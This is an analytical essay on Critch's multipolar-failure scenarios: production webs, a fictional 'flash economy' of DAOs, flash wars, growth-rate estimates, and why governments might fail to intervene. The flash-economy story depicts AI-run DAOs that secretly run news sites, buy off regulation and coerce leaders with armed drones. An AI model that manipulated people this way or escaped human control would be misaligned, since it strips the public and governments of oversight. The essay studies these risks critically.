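A few remaining human tasks also wouldn't prevent rapid growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 could help with the last one. He expects AI to take over the remaining tasks by then.

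That assumes people can switch jobs easily. A cashier can't start repairing chipmaking equipment next week, and people who can repair it are already scarce. Suppose every 100 units of steel in the robots-and-steel example also required one specialist technician, and there were only 16. Output could double four times, to 1,600 units, but then couldn't grow until someone trained more technicians. Those 16 people could also stop the whole loop by refusing to work, until somebody automated their jobs.

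## How quickly could such an economy or war unfold?

Critch's slow stories take years, which leaves time for someone to object or for a shortage of technicians to slow the process. In the fast version (1d), which he calls a flash economy, a production web forms within months.

A fictional company called CoinMart invents a digital currency, GasCoin. To get people to use it, CoinMart gives away bargaining software that developers can build into DAOs. Each DAO searches the web for deals that would profit other companies, emails the people who could make them, and takes a cut in GasCoin through smart contracts. These are programs that make a payment once certain conditions are met.

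| Time | What happens in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases the currency and the bargaining software |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are running |
| Day 60 | Dozens are running |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can model companies and the stock market very reliably, and many have started their own AI research |
| Days 90–100 | News sites secretly run by DAOs leak true information that makes companies readier to deal with them |
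| Day 150 | DAOs have deals with almost every major company |
| By month 6 | Work has begun on mines, factories and well-defended facilities |
| Months 6–12 | One DAO buys control of major real estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes and robotic farms |
| Start of year two | A DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, with visits from armed drones for some leaders; three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories |
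| Later months | People realize what is happening, can't stop it and eventually die out, as in 1a |

Hardly anyone objects along the way. At first, only well-connected executives and a few government agencies notice how many deals the DAOs are brokering. Later, many homeowners get free cars or yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. The three factory-building DAOs avoid a war by agreeing to divide the Earth, and the space above it, into three cones, while the people in Critch's stories keep failing to reach agreements with their rivals.

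### Checking the numbers

The housing project starts with 100,000 carpenters. Ten of them, helped by robots, can build a house in six hours. If each team of ten finishes one house per working day, the 10,000 teams build 10,000 houses a day, as Critch says. His comparisons are less reliable. He calls 100,000 almost 10% of the world's carpenters, but the United States alone has nearly a million. He also says 10,000 houses a day roughly matches the previous worldwide rate of urban construction. That is 3.65 million a year, which seems too low, since the United States alone has recently finished more than a million homes a year.

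By the end of the first year, robots have raised the rate to 100,000 houses a day. Critch describes this as fast enough to house a billion people within their children's lifetimes. With four people to a house, it would take about seven years at that rate and 68 years at the original 10,000 a day, so he may have used the earlier rate by mistake. None of these errors weakens the story much, and correcting most of them would make the project easier than he suggests.

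The factories are a bigger problem. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. If the old factories keep running, the total multiplies by six each day, and one factory becomes about 60 million after ten days. If each shuts down after a day, the total is still nearly 10 million. In either case, the number doubles every nine or ten hours.

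At that rate, factories occupying a square kilometer each would cover all the land on Earth during the eleventh day. If each occupied only a hectare, it would take about three days longer. In Critch's story, these events take months, so something must slow the factories down, and the depletion he mentions would have to begin within days.

### How fast can industry copy itself?

Published estimates are far slower. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would take a year to double, assuming it uses today's production methods, reinvests all its output and has already shifted toward making mostly machines and materials. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

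Construction is one reason for the difference. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, puts current best practice for building a large industrial facility at about six months. It cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days, about 670 times as long as Critch's six hours.

A simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* shows how much such a delay matters. Suppose each factory makes enough parts for *a* new factories a day, and each new factory takes *L* days to put together. The factories that open today use parts made *L* days ago, when there were fewer factories to make them. The daily growth rate *g* therefore has to satisfy

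*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

If *a* is 5, as in Critch's story, and *L* is 168, then *g* is about 0.03 and the number of factories doubles every 23 days. A realistic construction time makes growth much slower than in the story, but this is still very fast. The assumption that a factory can make the parts for five copies of itself in one day is less realistic than the construction time.

Binder also asks how much faster automated industry could grow if it dropped methods designed for expensive human workers, such as putting them in offices. A machine built to last 30 years would also be a poor investment. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than a billionfold over those 30 years, so the machine would be an insignificant part of it for nearly all of its working life. Some old methods might become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 needs less machinery than a modern one but many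 more workers, which is a good trade if robots are cheap. With changes like these, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* allows for decades of engineering advances and estimates how energy would limit growth. An economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels can replace the energy used to make them. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to do this. Today's panels take about a year. Binder designs a minimal system, with thin panels meant to last only one year, that could generate the energy used to make it in days. After he adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to move materials, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. Other industries, such as chipmaking, might be slower still.

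Living things can copy themselves much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed can double in less than 48 hours and one species of bacteria in less than ten minutes, so a doubling time of nine hours is possible for something that grows. But making robots requires steel and computer chips, and the paper estimates that their numbers could plausibly double within months.

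These figures describe industry that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, which has little automated industry, would take longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates that total output would take about five years to double if 13% of GDP went into the automated sector, and about twelve years if only 0.1% did. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the automated sector can make up the difference by doubling seven times.

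| Source | Doubling time | What is doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* | 9–10 hours | Self-copying factories |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* | 10 days to a month, at best | An energy system using advanced technology |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | 4–8 months | Automated industry using the best existing or past methods |
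| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | About a year | Automated industry using today's methods |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* | About 5 years | Today's whole economy, after AI can do all the work |

Even the slower estimates involve unusually fast growth. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months, to match the human population by 2050.

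Some people doubt that growth like this will happen. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowest, limit explosive growth by holding back everything that depends on them. A reader of Binder's first post suspected that chip factories would be such a link, perhaps by the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by building more of them. The main limitation, as a commenter on a Forethought podcast about the series noted, is that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

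Whether factories double in hours or months determines whether story 1d is fast or slow. If each factory occupies a square kilometer, one factory needs about 27 doublings to cover the world's land. That takes ten or eleven days at Critch's rate but 27 years at one doubling a year. A flash economy with ordinary factories would therefore become one of the slow stories soon after its first year, and people would have decades to respond to the part of it they could see.

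### What can an AI agent with a wallet do?

The first day of the story is already close to reality. In 2024, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released a toolkit that lets an AI agent hold digital currency, send payments, trade tokens and create smart contracts. In 2025 it released x402, a system for software to pay for data or computing power online. In 2026, an agent with these tools can buy a service from another agent without a bank account and, if its owner allows it, without a person approving each payment.

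By day 90, Critch's DAOs understand human institutions extremely reliably. Claude was not yet good at business in August 2026, when Binder wrote that watching it run a small store was a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand. The deals also pose a practical problem, because a mining company that signs a large contract usually wants to know whom it can sue, and it can't learn that from a digital wallet. The DAOs would need people or ordinary companies to sign for them, and finding those in almost every industry by day 150 would be difficult.

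### The flash wars

Critch's two war stories don't depend on building new factories. In both, Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor other countries' weapons, hoping to deter each other from attacking. In the first story, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, teams of people monitor the systems' output, under public orders to retaliate just as completely if they see an attack. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, which then retaliates as ordered.

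Critch accepts that both wars can be called accidents and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But a false alarm kills everyone only because each country has promised to answer an attack with annihilation. The countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate, conditions that fall under what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

The two descriptions lead to different remedies. Suppose a convincing false alarm happens once a century and always leads to war. Better sensors could halve the number of false alarms. A hotline, or a rule that nobody retaliates until a warhead has landed, might stop half of them from leading to war. Either would halve the risk, and a country could do both.

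The second version also assumes that the people do as they are told. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of American missiles, correctly judged it to be false, and reported a malfunction. People in the loop make a difference if they can doubt the machine and have a few minutes to do so. Critch's two versions may therefore differ more than their endings suggest.

He also considers slower wars, which give peacemakers more chances to intervene. He thinks this may make extinction less likely, but he can imagine two sides reluctantly building more and more lethal robots until nobody is left on either side.

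### The crash that lasted minutes

Automated systems have triggered each other before. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

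The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which uses the crash as a warning about military AI, says the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% in five minutes, with about $1 trillion in losses. But the 9% includes losses from earlier in the day. Stock indexes were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% or 6% within minutes.

At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in futures by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Some shares kept trading at absurd prices, including one cent, for several more minutes. The indexes recovered most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

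Within weeks, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. They later replaced these with limits on how far a stock's price can move in a short time, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. Falls of that size halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The crash supports Critch in one respect, since it didn't depend on a malfunction. The selling program followed its instructions, and the high-speed traders' programs were avoiding losses, as their owners wanted. The crash is less useful as a guide to how a flash war would end. One exchange could pause all trading in the contract for five seconds, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterward, but nobody could pause both countries' missiles or undo the damage of a war.

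### Would leaders hand over the decision?

A commenter on Critch's post described a hypothetical flash war in which the AI systems are trying to do what their leaders want. The leaders wrongly believe that the systems are very good at military strategy. The systems commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too quickly for anyone to intervene.

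A second commenter found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. The commenter argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should also be reasonably good at predicting the danger. Bargaining between two such systems could still fail and destroy both countries, but the leaders should have received an honest estimate of that risk beforehand.

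The first commenter replied that if leaders see an AI outperform people at logistics, intelligence and planning, they may assume that it is also better at bargaining with an enemy. Competition could discourage them from testing that assumption properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders kept the power to take back control, they might be afraid to use it during a war, when a few minutes of hesitation could mean losing.

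I find the reply mostly convincing, because the second commenter's argument relies on a forecast that would be unusually hard to check. An AI can learn to predict the weather from thousands of days of data. There has never been a nuclear war between two automated powers, so its forecast of one would depend on simulations, whose builders might share its mistakes. But leaders have understood the danger of a hair trigger since the Cold War without help from AI, and an AI adviser that failed to mention it would be worse than the advisers they already have.

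Some experts do want to delegate more. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) warned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave an American president too little time to make a considered decision. They proposed an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. Their argument holds even if machines have no better judgment than presidents, as long as a missile can arrive before a president can decide. This is a more plausible reason to delegate than the one in the commenter's story.

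### Do fast stories need less folly?

Another commenter argued that the fast stories are more likely than the slow ones to end in disaster once their conditions are in place. In a slow story, people must keep making the same mistake for years while the evidence against it accumulates. The commenter could think of no exact precedent for this, but thought the approach to the Second World War and the response to COVID-19 came close. In a fast story, the systems go wrong suddenly, and a brief failure to coordinate is enough for disaster. The commenter concluded that a slower takeoff would reduce the risk of multipolar failure, but would reduce the risk of disaster from a single AI system much more.

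This seems right, but "once their conditions are in place" leaves open how likely those conditions are. The flash economy needs less human folly than 1a because it has DAOs that can outwit nearly every institution by day 90 and factories that double before the end of a working day. If those are much less likely than a decade of bad decisions, the slow story could still be more probable. Critch's fast economy also includes plenty of folly, such as companies signing contracts with anonymous software and nuclear powers disarming at its suggestion.

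The flash war is a stronger example for the commenter. Rival countries already have missiles and distrust each other, and Lowther and McGiffin argued for automating the response because warning times are short. The main condition still missing is a government's decision to respond on a machine's warning alone, which it could make in an afternoon.

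## Why would people not stop it?

If a production web takes years to form, people have years to interfere with it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes six obstacles to doing so. Cheap goods hide the harm, nobody can read the companies' records, regulators have no antitrust case against them, and countries compete to host them. Later, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down.

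The first four obstacles matter early, when stopping the companies would be fairly easy but few people see a reason to, and the last two matter late, when everybody does. The story works only if the early obstacles last until the late ones are in place. If they end a few years too soon, people will have both a reason to stop the companies and the means to do it.

### Would anyone notice the harm?

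Low prices don't seem to make people trust the companies that offer them. Many AI products are free, but a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that more than half of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies. In Critch's fast story, by contrast, essentially everyone is pleased. However, general distrust of AI companies doesn't help a court determine which company did what.

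Cheap goods would also hide some harms better than others. A board might not notice for years that it had lost control of its company, but farmers would notice a well running dry. People would have the longest warning about oxygen loss, because burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Scientists would see a dangerous decline coming long before anyone had trouble breathing.

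Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. No one can taste the lead in a single meal, but it builds up and damages people's mental health. Regulators can catch it because they test food instead of waiting for customers to complain. A government could likewise monitor water tables and farmland directly, even if shoppers were happy.

The second obstacle, unreadable records, is weaker than it looks. In story 1a, auditors learn little because the companies have stopped using ordinary money. Yet some digital currencies, including Bitcoin, keep a public record of every payment, which investigators use to trace stolen funds. But the record doesn't include the reason for each payment, so an auditor might see that a mine paid a robot company a million times in one day but not know why.

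That ignorance protects the mine only if the government has to prove harm before it can act. Critch and Russell point out that American pharmacies and grocery stores must keep legible records. Under a similar rule for automated companies, a company that couldn't explain its payments would lose its permission to operate. Governments try something like this in story 1c, but it fails because the companies go to countries with looser rules.

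### Could a court stop the companies?

Critch writes that the companies' cheap goods make it difficult or impossible to bring a case against them, because antitrust policy relies on the **consumer welfare standard**. Under this standard, judges ask whether a company has harmed competition in a way that leaves buyers worse off. Higher prices are the usual evidence, but judges can also consider lower output, worse quality or less innovation. American courts adopted the standard in the late 1970s and still broadly follow it in 2026.

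A company that grows by selling good products cheaply usually passes this test. It can even have a monopoly, as long as it didn't gain or keep it by shutting out rivals. Since 1993, the Supreme Court has required anyone who challenges low prices as predatory to show that the company sold below its own costs and was likely to make back the losses later. If robots can build a chair for $5, a company can sell it for $6 without breaking this rule, even if every human carpenter goes out of business.

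But low prices don't make a company immune from antitrust law. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, which is free to users. Google had paid Apple and others billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. A production web company that signed similar contracts to keep out human-run rivals could also lose an antitrust case. It would face less legal risk if it bought from whichever supplier answered fastest, since a company's own choice of supplier isn't normally a conspiracy. The Google case also took nearly five years from the first filing to a decision on remedies, and the judge declined to make Google sell its browser.

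Critch is probably right that antitrust law would do little against the companies he describes. But he generalizes too quickly from antitrust to the whole legal system. If a company drains an aquifer or poisons a river, a state can sue under environmental law without mentioning consumers, and a neighboring farmer can sue over the damage to her land.

These laws work best against one company that has done one identifiable thing. If ten thousand companies each draw a lawful amount of water and the river dries up anyway, there may be nobody to sue. A legislature would have to lower the limit for all of them.

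Antitrust law could also hinder people who want to stop. In the comments under the 2021 post, Critch imagines boards that stop meeting with an automated chief executive in order to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would slow down, and he mentions antitrust law as one reason they might fail to agree to do so. Judges are usually suspicious when competitors agree to produce less, and good intentions may not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

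AI companies have already run into this problem. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), Congress had written the antitrust bill the companies had asked for by September 2026, but the bill getting a floor vote that week was about who pays for the power supply to data centers.

### Tobacco, oil and ants

Critch and Russell accept that it may sound strange for an industry to threaten the world. They point to two industries that people built and then found hard to control. Oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries, which makes their industry very difficult to shut down or even regulate, and tobacco companies did much the same for many years. An AI industry could behave similarly and much faster.

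Tobacco is partly an encouraging example. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General warned that smoking causes cancer. By the early 2020s, about 12% did. The industry delayed this decline for decades but couldn't prevent it. Insiders helped, including Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive who publicly described what his company knew. A fully automated company would have no such employee, though investigators might be able to search its software's records.

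Oil is a closer match for the production web than tobacco is, because people can't give it up as easily. A smoker can quit without changing how they heat their house or get to work, but a country that quits oil has to replace its cars and much of its heating. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

Critch and Russell also compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees. Some of these ants lose the ability to digest any other food, and so protect the trees. People would be in a similar position if they closed their own farms and forgot how to run them. In story 1c, governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive.

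Besides leaving a food company alone or turning it off, a government could seize it and keep it running under new management, as governments have done with failing banks. This would be possible only while somebody still understood the company well enough to run it, or had an AI system that understood it and would follow instructions.

The sixth obstacle is the hardest to believe as Critch first wrote it, because a company that built defenses against the police would alarm people long before water ran short. In the 2023 version, the facilities are "secure" rather than "well-defended". This is easier to believe, since a power station can have good locks and cybersecurity without an army. If soldiers did defend it, they would most likely be the government's, because the government would also depend on its electricity.

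### Shulman's case that governments would act

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made the most detailed argument in the comments that governments would step in. He first argued that only a few of them would need to act. The United States had a GDP of more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan. China had more than $14 trillion, and the world economy was more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

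These figures add up to only about 42% of the world economy, but the $130 trillion appears to be adjusted for differences in local prices, while the other figures aren't. Measured consistently at market exchange rates, the share was closer to two-thirds, which helps his argument.

Shulman observed that these powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If AI systems are aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about an approaching catastrophe, each government's superintelligent advisers will warn its leaders that they and everyone else are going to die. Within a country, the advisers could also help detect and suppress any attempt by a company or its software to overthrow the government.

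He thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown across countries, because they are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to accept a large loss and still stay ahead of everyone else. He also thought they would be well motivated. Addressing climate change mostly requires leaders to make sacrifices for people in other places and later decades, whereas this danger would resemble nuclear war, in which the leaders themselves would die.

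Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could prevent it. Otherwise, he concluded, good alignment between each AI system and its principal "basically blocks the scenarios above". He later added that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

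### Critch's reply

Critch asked how confident Shulman was and gave his own estimates. He put at least a 10% chance on a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity unintentionally goes extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. He described these numbers as the odds at which he would bet if the bets could be paid out.

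Critch didn't derive these estimates from a model, so they mainly show which danger worried him more. He also said both had fallen significantly over the previous three years, as computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments began pressing technology companies. This somewhat supports Shulman, since Critch already expected governments to respond to some extent.

In the comments, Critch described how a race could escape the leaders' attention. In the example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group forms that cares more about efficient business. Its automated companies make A more productive, and by the time B feels threatened, A's leaders have too little power to restrain the group. B then lets a similar group develop so that it can keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders of A and B call a meeting, but the steps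 add up. If A's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than B's, it would grow almost 50% relative to B's in 20 years.

Another commenter doubted that the companies that ignore people would win so easily. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on people. The commenter estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the share would fall by only about a third, and the investor would be almost 7,000 times richer than before. Taxes usually move more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and the commenter thought that countries with low taxes would gain ground even more slowly.

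Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He disagreed about the early years of takeoff, when he expected companies that cared only about power to gain influence quickly because the people who built them had failed to reach a bargain. The commenter asked what advantage these companies would have. Critch answered that people with other values would often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in such companies or copying them. This explains how the companies would spread once they were ahead but, as the commenter pointed out, not how they would get ahead.

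The comparison with nuclear war is also less reassuring than Shulman suggests. A nuclear explosion is obviously harmful, and a country doesn't have to give up cheap goods to avoid starting a war. A production web would provide years of benefits before anyone suffered much. During those years, when an agreement would be easiest to carry out, the problem would be more like climate change.

Honest advisers would help, but their advice might be hard to act on. Suppose an adviser says that the chance of disaster is 20% if both countries continue, 18% if only one stops and 2% if both stop. Neither country has much reason to stop alone, since it would fall behind the other and reduce the danger by only two percentage points. The countries still need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other is keeping it.

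Governments would still be in a much better position than the boards in Critch's story. Two governments that have heard the same warning can at least start talking, and they can make laws that bind thousands of companies at once. Shulman's argument assumes that leaders want humanity to survive, and a leader who believed that AI should succeed humanity would not want that. If leaders do want humanity to survive, the disagreement is mostly about whether the warning would be clear and early enough.

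### Would inefficient companies slow the process?

The objection that real companies can stay inefficient for years is strongest where they face little competition. A water utility with a legal monopoly won't lose its customers if it takes a week to sign a contract. Governments also pay for inefficiency on purpose, such as when they subsidize farms that couldn't compete with imports or store oil they hope never to need.

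A production web could still form in such an economy, because it needs only one efficient supplier in each industry it uses. The inefficient companies would later provide spare capacity. If people still ran a tenth of the farms and power stations, a shutdown would be terrible, but they could start rebuilding from those sites and would know how. Critch and Russell's version has no such reserve, because almost every company automates completely or closes.

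Governments are inefficient too, however, and slow companies leave time to respond only if legislatures aren't even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for help with a problem much like the one facing Critch's boards. Stan (2026) reported on their open letter in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They write that society may need to buy time, but that every company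 and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

The AI company employees asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case people decide they need one. This was less than some headlines suggested. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described them as urging the government to slow AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

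The letter is good evidence for Critch's view of competition because it comes from people who feel the pressure themselves. It is also consistent with Shulman's view because they took the problem to one of the few governments that could act on it.

The first answers were discouraging. Saunders reported that in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. President Trump also rejected calls for a slowdown, citing Chinese competition. David Sacks, who had designed the administration's approach to AI, told Amodei to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission. Sacks's reply doesn't address the difficulty described in the letter, which is that Anthropic can slow down without permission, but doing so wouldn't slow its competitors.

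Amodei tried again in November with a more detailed plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its main idea as a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Under the plan, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

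Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit on its own, while its chief executive wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference may roughly indicate how much competition matters, although a company might also begin with a short delay to see whether the rule works.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. According to Axios, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But the rules might still make AI safer.

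Other opponents worry more about China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by outside experts, opens by forecasting that the race between the United States and China will probably intensify. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that developing AI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. If experts disagree about whether speed is dangerous, AI advisers might not give every leader the same clear warning.

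Opinion in Congress is moving toward regulation. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, though many may have meant something much milder than a pause. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

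American states have moved faster. The Paypers, a business news site, reported in November that California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is the opposite of what happens in story 1c, since California regulated the leading American AI companies even though most of them are based there.

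The penalties are small, however. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The state laws also mainly address the second obstacle, unreadable records. They would help people notice a problem, but they don't limit how much of the economy companies may automate.

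The European Union fits story 1c better. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Competition with other countries was part of the reason, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late. The amendment that postponed the rules also banned apps that make fake nude images, so European governments were still willing to pass new restrictions when the harm was easy to see.

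All these efforts concern AI developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. A production web would also include mines, builders and power companies in many countries, which would be harder to bring into one agreement. Controlling the developers could avoid the need for such a wide agreement, since the other companies would need their software, but only until capable systems became widely available.

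Shulman has since told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he doesn't support voluntary pauses by AI companies. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to what he calls "crunch time". Waiting would give governments better evidence of the danger and a clearer reason to agree. It would also give companies more time to become indispensable, so the plan depends on governments recognizing crunch time before the companies become too important to shut down.

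## What is a robust agent-agnostic process?

Critch introduces the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is **robust** because if a shop window distracts one of them, the others keep walking and she hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route and whoever is behind tends to follow. The walk is also **agent-agnostic** because people switch between these roles along the way, and the group arrives whoever is leading.

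A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A line of people passing buckets to a fire is agent-agnostic because anyone can stand anywhere in it, but it isn't robust, because the water stops if one person leaves and nobody closes the gap. A climber's attempts on a mountain are robust if she returns after every storm, but they aren't agent-agnostic, since they end if she retires.

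Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Someone who drops out alone misses dinner with her friends, but if everyone changes plans, she loses nothing. He suspects some routes to extinction are similar. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around all of them.

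The comparison depends on what he calls a "fragile consensus". The friends don't care much where they eat. If half of them had already paid for their meals, changing the group's mind would be much harder.

### What keeps the process on course?

Critch thinks a process that recovers from disturbances probably has a **control loop**, a feedback mechanism that pushes it back on course. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. In the walking group, the distracted walker sees the gap and speeds up.

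In the production web, the control loop is competitive pressure. A company that keeps its human managers while its rivals automate loses orders and has less money to invest. Its owners can then automate, sell to someone who will, or go out of business. In each case, automated companies end up with a larger share of production, whatever the owners wanted.

The same loop operates in every version of the story, which is why Critch thinks control loops are useful to look for. Someone who has found one can predict part of the future, or try to change it, without knowing who will do what.

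Unlike a thermostat, which turns the heating off when the room is warm enough, competition has no target speed at which it stops. It keeps pushing companies to get faster for as long as being faster wins them business.

Critch therefore treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of **mechanism design**, which means choosing rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. He also connects RAAPs to the sociological concept of a field, a social arena whose structure helps explain what people in it do.

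### Is the process itself an agent?

Critch offers an optional definition for readers who would like to think of a RAAP as an agent. Call the process *R* and the people, companies or programs that carry it out *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, its host agents. *R* counts as an agent running on them if it meets two conditions:

- The boundary between *R* and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the host agents.
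- *R* tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with the part of it that runs on one host.

A company's purchasing process, for example, includes the hours a buyer spends comparing steel prices but not her weekends. It includes part of her and part of each of her colleagues, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second if a colleague can take over when she is ill.

Critch thinks this definition might lead to interesting research, but he advises against using it to read the stories because it would cause more confusion than it's worth. Neither condition requires *R* to want anything, but people usually expect an agent to have goals, so they might well start asking what competition wants and how to persuade it to stop. It's more useful to ask which companies lose money when they slow down, and why.

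### Roles and market structure

Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" as referring to settings where roles such as producer and consumer account for the major decisions better than the identities of particular agents do. To understand how a production web formed, one would need to know that steel buyers preferred suppliers who answered quickly, but not which steel company automated first.

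Gilbert also called the behavior he wanted to explain "path-dependent", meaning that early events limit what can happen later. This seems to conflict with Critch's claim that the order of automation doesn't matter. The two views are compatible if later outcomes depend on the early structure of the market, such as whether it has one supplier or fifty, and very little on who the suppliers are.

He thought multipolar failure would most likely come from particular market failures, and that preventing them might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. Those grounds would have to be chosen carefully, because splitting a monopoly into ten rivals would give each a stronger reason to automate quickly, which is the pressure that drives the production web. Antitrust action would help more if it stopped a company from controlling something people need, such as farmland.

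### Robust or resilient?

Critch wasn't sure that "robust" was the right word and asked readers whether "resilient" would be better. One commenter preferred "resilient", arguing that in everyday language something robust is hard to change, while something resilient changes and then recovers. On this view, the process is resilient, which makes its outcome robust.

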